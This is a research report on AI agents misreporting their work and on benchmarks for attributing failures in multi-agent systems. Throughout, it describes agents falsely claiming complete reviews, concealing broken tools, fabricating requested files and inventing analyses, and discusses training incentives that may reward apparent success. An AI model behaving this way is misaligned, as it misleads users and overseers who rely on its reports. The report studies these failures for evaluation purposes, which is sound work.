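If the shop's agent pays the $240 without checking that the coffee machine came back, the refund exists and the agent's report is true. Neither the payment database nor a customer complaint will reveal the fault. Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, and disqualified any successful run that violated one of six further requirements: the agent had to follow the company's policy, state it correctly, report data accurately, claim only actions it had taken, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

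Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one test. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. Kimi had been behind Mistral but was then ahead of it, at 27%.

The judge in this study was GPT-5, which had the policy, the answer key and the full transcript. The researchers read all 131 airline runs it flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable to Advani's much weaker results for judges, which measure something else. It shows that the flags were usually correct, but not how many violations the judge missed. Missed violations matter for the comparison between models because GPT-5 was also one of the agents tested and came out best.

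How often successful runs break rules depends on which rules are counted. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect reward on tau2-bench contained a violation. However, the most common violation across all the study's runs was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which may be harmless. *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, uses rules with clearer consequences. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs and broke a rule in 254 of those, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Newer models also break rules. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases and broke a rule in 36% of those it completed.

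Checking the environment state therefore can't replace reading the trace. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) notes that, for phone agents, a database snapshot doesn't show whether the agent disclosed protected information during the task. Finding overclaims, the subject of OverclaimBench (discussed below), also requires reading the trace.

### Finished tasks that agents do not declare

Chen and colleagues placed agents in simulated homes with tasks such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agent sees one camera image at a time, gets no message about whether an action worked, and must end with a report, such as "success" or "open". Software scores the report separately from the state of the home. World completion, W, is the share of episodes that end with the home in the right state. Benchmark success, B, also requires a correct report, so W − B is the share in which the home ended in the right state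 but the agent did not give a correct report.

Across 1,000 episodes, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks (40.4% and 39.9%), but their benchmark success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting completion, mostly by continuing to move around.

A small difference between W and B doesn't make a model's reports reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 had a difference of only 4 points, but it gave a false report in 70% of all episodes. It completed few tasks, so it had few finished ones to leave undeclared. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of the false claims of success in the study came when the agent had not moved closer to the target. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether these agents misjudged the scene or used the report to end the episode.

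They also tried telling agents when an object was too far away or the path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate then rose by 14 points, and it reported nearly all of the additional completions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ended without any report, and its benchmark success rose by less than one point. So for some models, better information about each action helps with the task but doesn't produce a correct final report.

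The rates come from simulated homes with deliberately sparse feedback, and a payment tool normally returns some reply, so they don't carry over to refunds. The same fault could still occur with refunds. An agent that fails to recognise a completed refund may request it again, which risks double payment just as a misleading "failed" status in MCP does. Advani's AppWorld data might also contain cases of this fault. Advani excluded 3,120 runs as incomplete because the agent never wrote a status, but some of those agents may have finished the task before they stopped.

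## Coding agents that claim a complete review: OverclaimBench

When a developer asks an agent to look through 200 files for security flaws, the agent's report can look the same whether it opened all of the files or a fifth of them. Unlike a refund, which can be confirmed in a payment database, the review can be checked only against the agent's trace. Smyth and colleagues, most of them at Tara Research or at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, built OverclaimBench to compare reports with traces. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews in the September 2026 study, and they claimed a complete review in just over half of those cases.

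### Five review tasks and a lenient rule

Each task asks for a one-page brief based on a folder of files in which the researchers had planted defects.

| Task | Files that count | Planted defects | One of the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers and returns them |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | The response to a fraud alarm is switched off |
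| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | The software checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof step is wrong |
| Planning a software team's next weeks of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success but has been failing for weeks |

The study covered twelve models: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models with downloadable weights. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line products, so that the results would apply to software people use, and the other four ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three tasks involving code. No tool was broken, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents. Every folder fit in the proprietary models' context windows, so lack of room can't explain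 why they left files unread.

The study counted a file as touched once any tool's output contained a line unique to that file, so a single search hit was enough. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs, saw 57% of their lines and told the user it had read all 240. The study counts this review as complete. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Anyone who takes "read" to mean "read in full" would find more false claims than the study did.

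An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then labelled the reports of the incomplete reviews. It received the agent's final message, the saved report and the list of touched and untouched files. It labelled a report an explicit overclaim if the agent claimed to have read files in full, had not touched at least one of them and gave no qualification that excused the gap. Otherwise it decided whether the agent had admitted the gap or left it out. This is easier than the task Advani gave to LLM judges, which was to work out from a conversation whether the agent's task had succeeded.

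When Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each report eight more times, all eight labels agreed for 91.1% of the reports. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but its labels could still be wrong, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels. They print 17 example reports whose labels are easy to accept, but they chose those examples for being clear.

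### What the agents reported

The study's labels give these counts.

| Model | Runs | Every file touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
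| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Opus 5 told a user that its reading of 221 files was "not a sample", though it had never opened 46 of them, including the one that contained the only planted defect it missed. Yet Opus 5 can evidently report a partial review accurately, since in another run it said that it had read 74 proofs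 line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

Smyth and colleagues classify both false reports and reports that don't mention coverage as misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The 52.8% for false reports alone is the firmer figure. The researchers accept that an agent can reasonably write a one-page brief from targeted searches, and a report that doesn't mention coverage misleads only a reader who assumes that the agent opened everything. But the prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so reports that didn't mention coverage left part of the request unanswered. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and Terra had not opened 85 of them.

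The ranking of the models depends on the measure. Grok made the fewest explicit false claims, but it was silent so often that about three quarters of its incomplete reviews count as misleading. Opus 5 was never silent and had the lowest share of misleading reviews among its incomplete ones, at 59%.

These percentages should not be generalized to other kinds of work, because there are only five tasks and the results vary a great deal between them. The researchers mostly used Claude Opus while designing the tasks, which may have made the results worse for that model or for Anthropic's models in general. They also made the folders large and scattered the defects, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce false claims. They are keeping the files private so that future models can't train on them, so other researchers have to apply for access to repeat the study exactly.

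The table omits eight runs by the DeepSeek and Qwen models because they ended without a review, some with a message that work was still under way. The researchers reran them and counted the second attempts instead, which changed no overall result by more than half a percentage point. A runtime like the shop's in the refund example would have stored "completed" for the first attempts too.

### The defects that users did not hear about

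A false claim of coverage would do little harm if agents skipped only unimportant files, so OverclaimBench checked every report for each defect planted in that task's files.

| What the agent did | Checks | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Left files out without mentioning it | 650 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 478 | 76.8% |

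Users who received a false claim of full coverage were therefore unaware of more than half of the defects. The agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects are hardest to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to review the remaining files.

The agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen every line needed to recognise them, and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim adds to the damage by removing the user's reason to check. The 58.2% and 32.4% figures are only roughly comparable because the two groups contain different mixes of tasks. The paper's discussion also describes their ratio, 1.8, as the relative chance that a run misses at least one defect, but the published counts are of individual checks.

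Even a complete trace can't show how carefully an agent read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof on its own and asked it to sign off. In some runs, the model restated the wrong step in its correct form, certified the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suspect that it recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. An audit that only checks which files an agent opened would pass these runs.

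### Reviews that subagents carry out

Dividing a review among subagents is an obvious remedy for unread files, since each subagent can take a manageable share. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models through the five tasks under two instructions. One told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine their findings itself, and the other told it to do everything alone. Each model did each task 20 times under each instruction, for a total of 1,200 runs. The agents followed the instruction about subagents in every run.

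Subagents improved coverage for every model. On average, agents working alone touched 86.9% of the files and reported 49.9% of the defects. With subagents, they touched 97.3% and reported 69.6%. The effect on honesty is harder to interpret. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Outcome | Working alone, 600 runs | With subagents, 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 258 | 405 |
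| Gap admitted | 66 | 12 |
| Gap not mentioned | 69 | 85 |
| Complete review falsely claimed | 207 | 98 |

A user who requires subagents is less likely to receive a misleading report. The number of such reports fell from 276 to 183 because fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and almost no reports admitted that the review was incomplete. With subagents, the misleading share for individual models ranged from 83% to 100%, though the 83% is for Opus 5, which had only six incomplete reviews left.

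These results don't establish that delegation makes agents less honest, because the instruction also changed which reviews were incomplete. Judging from the averages, an incomplete review missed about 23% of the files when an agent worked alone and about 8% when subagents took part, and a smaller gap may be easier to overlook. However, in the main study, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Another possibility is that the orchestrator didn't know about the gap because it saw only its subagents' summaries.

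The published results don't show which of these explanations is right, because the researchers pooled everything that the orchestrator and its subagents read. Suppose an orchestrator says it has covered all 100 files, but the pooled trace shows that ten were never opened. A subagent may have skipped the ten and reported that it had read its whole share. Or the subagent may have reported skipping them, and the orchestrator left that out of its summary. Or the orchestrator may never have assigned them to a subagent. OverclaimBench gives all three cases the same label, although the false claim starts with the subagent in the first case and with the orchestrator in the other two.

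In the first case, as in the refund example, the orchestrator's message doesn't meet the study's definition of an overclaim. For delegated reviews, an explicit overclaim is therefore best understood as a finding about the whole system. A customer can learn from it that the report is false, but the vendor still has to find out which component to repair.

Attribution should be possible with the same data, since the researchers' software collects each subagent's session before merging it into the run. An auditor could compare each subagent's report with what that subagent had read, then compare the orchestrator's final message with the files it had assigned and the reports it had received. The claim-to-evidence graphs discussed later in this report would record these links from the start. Attribution is a problem in only part of the main study, because agents chose to delegate in 356 of its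 1,140 runs, and in the other 784 only one model could have made the claim.

Some agents made attribution easier without being told to. In one complete review of the infrastructure files, Fable 5 said which parts it had read itself and which it had left to a search agent, and that it had verified the search agent's main findings. The benchmark's coverage label confirms that the files were read, but not that Fable 5 verified the findings.

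### Claims passed upward

The clearest published sign that orchestrators may repeat their subagents' assurances is still the remark in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model can relay such claims without verifying them. Claude Mythos 5 wrote the remark with access to many of Anthropic's internal chat channels. It also recommended acknowledging in the card how little its automated tests cover settings with several agents.

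More is known about how agents report to the people they work for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on organisations, where it describes subordinates hiding bad news from superiors. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle and counted how often the final answer did not mention the obstacle.

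| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading a file is broken | Does not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | Does not report the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies beside it | Answers from the other file and does not report the failure | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
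| There is no tool for downloading the requested file | Does not report the failure | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The requested file does not exist | Does not report the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the last two groups, agents sometimes wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. On average, this happened in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those where the file did not exist. The researchers treated an agent as honest if its answer or the file gave any hint that the content was invented.

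Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition doesn't depend on intent. They apply the same test of success to the final report and the trace, and deception occurs when the report passes and the trace fails, which is close to an overclaim. Some logs do suggest more than carelessness. One agent recorded that it had found no value for a drug dose and then answered with a specific number. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-5, which was also the judge.

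The follow-up tests are relevant to how an orchestrator should word its instructions. When the researchers stopped requiring three of the models to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice among given options, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Explicit orders not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced concealment, but it remained between 25% and 50%.

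An orchestrator often requires answers in a fixed format so that it can process them. If the shop's orchestrator accepts only "issued" or "not issued" from its subagent, the subagent cannot report the reply "accepted, queued". Adding "queued" and "could not check" as permitted answers would be an easy precaution. It is not known whether this works between two agents, because Guo and colleagues studied only reports to a human user.

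Pressure in an agent's instructions may make false claims more likely. In one test in *DecepEval* (2026), the instructions urged an agent to report progress and warned that an honest report of unchanged code would bring an immediate penalty. The agent gave a misleading report, whereas under neutral instructions it truthfully said that it had not delivered the work. Rates of deception were higher under pressure in all three kinds of task. OverclaimBench applied no such pressure, so the false claims it found need another explanation.

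### False reports in everyday use

These experiments use tasks that researchers designed, and two of them set out to provoke false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work, using 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded the poorly supported ones. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by claiming that something worked when the developer's next message showed that it didn't.

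The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which something visibly went wrong, not of all sessions. It also leaves out every false report that the developer believed, fixed without comment or discovered after the session. The case of the customer with the coffee machine would be missing from such data, because the conversation ends before the payment service rejects the refund.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became rarer per developer message over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. Part of the growth may come from a change in the tools people use. Command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, and misreporting accounts for 26.7% of episodes in command-line agents, compared with 20.4% in agents built into code editors. When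 the researchers analysed the two groups separately, the share still rose in both, but the trend was no longer statistically significant in either.

The logs contain little evidence of who started a false claim, because the researchers merged subagents' output into the main agent's messages before the analysis and couldn't determine a cause for nearly half of the misreporting. Few episodes of any kind ended with a visible solution, and in 91.5% of those that did, the agent corrected the problem only after the developer objected.

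Model developers have better access to such evidence, and Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its automated audit. In about 3,200 simulated sessions, one model tries to draw out bad behaviour from Opus 5, and Mythos 5 rates the result on several dozen scales. Opus 5 misled users about as often as recent Claude models, or less often, and was markedly better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work. This agrees with its relatively low misleading rate in OverclaimBench. Customers can't use the scores to work out what fraction of completion claims are false. Anthropic notes that the scores' absolute level depends on the choice of scenarios, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.

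The card also reports that monitoring of internal use found answers that seriously misrepresented the computation behind them in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. This rate isn't directly comparable with the same model's 36 false claims in 100 file reviews, because most outputs in ordinary use don't summarise a long review and the monitoring counted a narrower and more serious kind of case. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a lower tendency to claim falsely that a task is complete than in previous models. Anthropic made these measurements of its own products, largely with its own models, so OverclaimBench is valuable partly as an outside check.

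### Explanations from training

Smyth and colleagues favour an explanation based on how companies train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader relies on the final report, a report that convincingly claims skipped work was done can score as well as a report of real work, and it takes less effort. Honestly admitting that work was skipped may score worse than both. The study draws on a description of this pattern by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who calls it a search for "apparent success".

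This explanation has two versions. In the first, false reports fooled the grader during training, so the model learned directly to make them. In the second, the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Training then never separated doing the work from claiming it, and the difference appeared only when users set longer and duller tasks. If the first version is right, false reports should show up among the high-scoring attempts in training records. Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found invented tool output and claims of checks the model hadn't made. In one case, the model guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and then described an analysis of the picture. But the card doesn't report how the grader scored these attempts.

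OpenAI has given the most direct account of a cause. According to Smyth and colleagues, it traced false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. GPT-5's results in Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of training helps unevenly. GPT-5 was the only model that always reported that a requested file didn't exist, but it concealed a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases and a missing download tool in 72.5%.

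The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, falsely claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that the training failed, because nobody tested the same models without it. The file reviews were also long but possible, and training a model to admit that a task can't be done may not teach it to admit that it stopped early.

Guo and colleagues suggest a further cause. A tool's error message is just another line of text in the context, and an agent may treat it as a small problem to work around. This could explain some of their results, but not those of OverclaimBench, where the tools worked.

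Agents might also lose track of what they have done. If so, they should err in both directions, sometimes reporting unfinished work when they have finished. OverclaimBench can't test this because it labels any run that touched every file as complete, without asking the judge about the agent's report. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares reports of both finished and unfinished work with the records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but this pattern fits a learned preference for reporting success better than it fits poor memory. It also suggests that an auditor with limited time should check claims of success first.

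Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming, and outsiders could hardly do so with commercial models. A developer could test it by training two copies of one model on the same tasks with different graders. The first copy's grader would read only the final report, while the second copy's grader would also compare the report with the trace. If the explanation is right, the second copy should make fewer false claims about its reviews, even if it leaves just as many files unread.

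## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure: Who&When and later benchmarks

Showing that a report is false doesn't explain why the task failed. Developers usually find the cause by reading the log of the run, which is slow when several models have exchanged dozens of messages. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether a language model can do this instead. The best early methods identified the responsible agent in about half of the failed runs and the exact step in about one in seven. Later work has roughly doubled the accuracy for steps, but it has also raised doubts about whether a failure always has one responsible step.

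### The earliest correction that would have saved the run

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and several other institutions posed the problem in May 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs. They define a cause counterfactually, by what would have happened if one action had been different.

Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. In a failed run, the pair (i, t) is a candidate if replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and letting the run continue from there, changes Z from 1 to 0. If there are several candidates, the one with the lowest t gives the decisive error and the responsible agent.

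Applied to the refund, the definition gives this result.

| Step | What happened | Correct action | Refund after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator puts an old payment reference in its instruction | Copy the reference of the right payment | Paid |
| 2 | The subagent requests the refund with that reference | Compare the reference with the order and correct it | Paid |
| 3 | The subagent reports "refund issued" | Report "accepted, queued" | Rejected that night |
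| 4 | The orchestrator tells the customer that the shop has refunded $240 | Say that the refund is in the queue | Rejected that night |

Steps 1 and 2 are both candidates. Step 1 comes first, so the orchestrator is the responsible agent, although the subagent was the first to say the refund was done.

The last two rows assume that nobody follows up on a queued refund. If the orchestrator checked such refunds the next morning, a truthful report at step 3 could have led it to find the rejection and try again. Step 3 would then also be a candidate, though not the earliest.

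The result also depends on what counts as failure. If an auditor asks only whether the message to the customer was true that afternoon, the decisive error would be the subagent's report at step 3. Correcting the reference would not make the message true, because the refund would still be in the queue.

### The Who&When data and three ways of reading a log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions that take several steps of research and reasoning. Of these, 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a managing model assembles a new team of specialists for each task, and 58 come from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team. *FALAT* (2026), a later attribution method, counts 127 systems, apparently by treating each of CaptainAgent's teams as a separate system, so the data are less varied than data from 127 unrelated systems would be. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) criticises the benchmark's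 small size and limited variety.

Human annotators labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. This required them to work out what each agent was trying to do, decide what the correct action would have been, and judge whether the run would then have succeeded. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the annotators did this by inspecting logs. The labels therefore depend on expert estimates of what would have happened, which nobody tested by rerunning the tasks with the correct action.

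Labeling is also slow. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had experts label every step of new runs from the same two systems. One expert needed about 31 minutes for a Magentic-One run and 14 minutes for a CaptainAgent run, for a total of 346 hours across three experts and 289 runs.

The Who&When researchers tested three ways for a language model to do the job.

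| Method | Procedure | Model calls for a log of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step. | 1 |
| Step by step | The model reads the log one step at a time, decides each time whether the error is there, and stops at the first yes. | Up to 32 |
| Binary search | The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains. | 5 |

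Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step worked best for finding the step, with 14.2%. One plausible reason is that a model needs the whole log to understand the agents' roles and see how the run ended, but overlooks details in so much text. When it goes step by step, though, it has to judge an early mistake before it can see whether a later agent repaired it. Combining methods didn't solve the problem. *Artifact-to-Capability* reports that a hybrid method found the right step in 12.28% of the Magentic-One runs.

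A vendor relying on these methods would have examined the wrong agent in almost half the cases and the wrong step in about six out of seven.

### What fuller traces add

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but omit some of what it read, such as its prompt and the exact history it could see. In the refund case, such a log would show the wrong reference in the orchestrator's instruction, but not whether the orchestrator had picked the wrong one of two references or had received only the wrong one from the order system.

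Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be attributed reliably from outputs alone. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. TraceElephant records each step's full input and output, the tool results and the system's configuration, and includes the software needed to repeat each run.

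TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, or formally, the first step after which every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, this definition would often place the decisive step very late, since a model might still detect an early mistake by chance. In the refund example, it could be the orchestrator's last message, because until then some component could have checked the reference and asked again.

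The annotators therefore attributed a failure to a later component if that component was explicitly assigned to catch the mistake and missed it. In the shop, no component is assigned to check references, so the orchestrator remains responsible. If the vendor had told the subagent to compare every reference with its order, the same mistakes would count against the subagent under this rule, but the orchestrator would still be responsible under the Who&When definition. The rule helps decide which component failed to do its job, but a vendor and a shop that use different definitions could read the same trace and blame different components.

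Three annotators first worked independently. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. The main experiments used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
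| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| An agent that opens individual steps as needed | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same agent, with replay of suspected steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Without the correct answer, the best results fell to 60.6% and 27.6%. This condition is more realistic for many products, because a vendor may know that a customer complained but not what the agent should have done.

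To measure how much the additional information helped, Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the system description. The accuracy of the agent that opens individual steps then fell to 54% for identifying the responsible agent and 17% for identifying the step. The paper's headline gain of 76% is the relative increase in step accuracy from 17% to 30%. In absolute terms, full traces added about 12 percentage points for agents and 13 for steps.

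Early mistakes were hard to find even with full traces. In Magentic-One runs, the judge identified the mistaken step in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the run, compared with 52% when it was in the last third. A bad plan at the start may cause no visible problem until a later search fails, and the judge then tends to pick the search as the mistake. The wrong payment reference is a similar case, because the payment service initially accepts the request and rejects it only at night.

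The decisive errors in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent cluster near the beginning of the run, but *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which covers customer-service and coding agents, often finds the critical error in the middle or late part.

### How far the early figures have been overtaken

*DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method on all of the original Who&When data with three different models and found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs, compared with 14.2% in the original study. It identified the responsible agent in 41% to 47% of runs, lower than the early record of 53.5%, but that record came from the all-at-once method. Part of the gain in step accuracy may come from how the two studies average their results, because two thirds of the pooled runs are short CaptainAgent runs.

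Many wrong answers were close. The prediction was within one step of the label in about 41% of runs and within three steps in about 60%. A close prediction helps a developer who will read the surrounding messages anyway. But the three-step margin is lenient for CaptainAgent runs, which have a median of only ten steps, because a window of three steps on each side can cover seven of them.

Papers on specialised methods claim larger gains. *AgenTracer* trained a model with eight billion parameters on failures whose causes its researchers had established by replay or by inserting errors. The model outperformed much larger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* claimed the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, but step accuracy remained markedly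 below agent accuracy for every method it compared.

These claims need independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues found no runnable code for AgenTracer and three other methods. They tried to rebuild all four but could not match the published results.

For general-purpose judges, step accuracy has risen from about 14% to between 22% and 33%, though reaching 33% required complete traces and replay. Agent accuracy reached 67% under the same favourable conditions. These accuracies are high enough to suggest where a developer should look first, but too low for a vendor to assign blame automatically.

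Judges do much better when the question is broader. *Verifying the Verifiers* tests whether judges can tell if a failure on a software task was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. The best judge was GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code and tests. Its chance-corrected agreement with human labels was 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Weaker judges attributed too many failures to the task. A vendor could use such a judge to discard invalid test cases before looking for the component at fault.

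Creating failures deliberately can make the labels more reliable. *Who&When Pro* starts with successful runs, replays each one exactly up to a chosen step, and inserts an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. It contains 12,326 such failures, and its labels come from running the task with and without the error instead of from an annotator's estimate.

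But inserted errors may look different from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the answer. In AFTraj, another benchmark, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) removed leftover construction data that gave away where the errors were before testing on Who&When Pro. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the wrong payment reference in a real log.

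### Early stopping and missing checks in the MAST taxonomy

Some developers want to know what kind of mistake recurs across many runs, which an agent's name and a step number don't show. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures into 14 types, in a scheme called MAST. Four of the types concern when an agent stops or how it checks its work. The MAST shares below come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

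| Failure type | Meaning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agent does not recognise that the task is complete. | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent stops before the task is complete. | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agent does not check its output, or checks only part of it. | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agent checks a wrong output and approves it. | 9.1% |

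The last three form MAST's verification category, which accounts for 23.5% of the failures. *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages changed between revisions of the MAST paper, so figures from different versions should not be mixed.

The refund fits two of these types. The system stopped while the refund was still in the queue, which is premature termination, and no component checked the payment database, which is missing verification. Incorrect verification would require a checker that read "refund issued" and approved it. Agents that keep working after finishing, like some in the simulated homes, belong in the first row.

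None of these labels mentions the wrong payment reference. They identify a weakness that let the mistake through, and fixing it would help with other mistakes too, but a label alone doesn't establish that the weakness caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 14% of its successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification is clearly associated with failure, but many runs succeeded despite it, and a hard task might cause both.

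### Failures with more than one cause

The Who&When definition always selects one step if there are any candidates, even when several corrections would have worked. In the refund example, either the orchestrator or the subagent could have prevented the failure. Choosing the earlier step is a convention for producing a single label, and that step may not be the best one to fix. The vendor might prefer to have the subagent compare every reference with its order, because this would also catch wrong references from other sources.

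Other failures have no candidate. Suppose that the orchestrator copies the wrong reference and the subagent also types $2,400 instead of $240. The payment service would reject the refund for either mistake, so correcting only one of them, with everything else unchanged, would not turn the failure into a success.

Experts reading real logs often disagree about which steps were at fault. In and colleagues gave three experts the same 289 failed runs and asked them to mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement concerned strategy. If an agent starts by writing code, an expert who thinks it should have searched the web may mark that step as a mistake, while an expert who accepts either approach would not.

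In and colleagues conclude that early results were poor because the benchmarks allow only one answer, not because the models were weak. They let models mark several steps and scored how well the resulting ranking matched the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guessing.

This shows that models can find steps that experts also consider faulty, but not that they can find the decisive one, because the experts were asked for every faulty step and the Who&When annotators only for the most important. Asking for every faulty step also leaves more room for disagreement.

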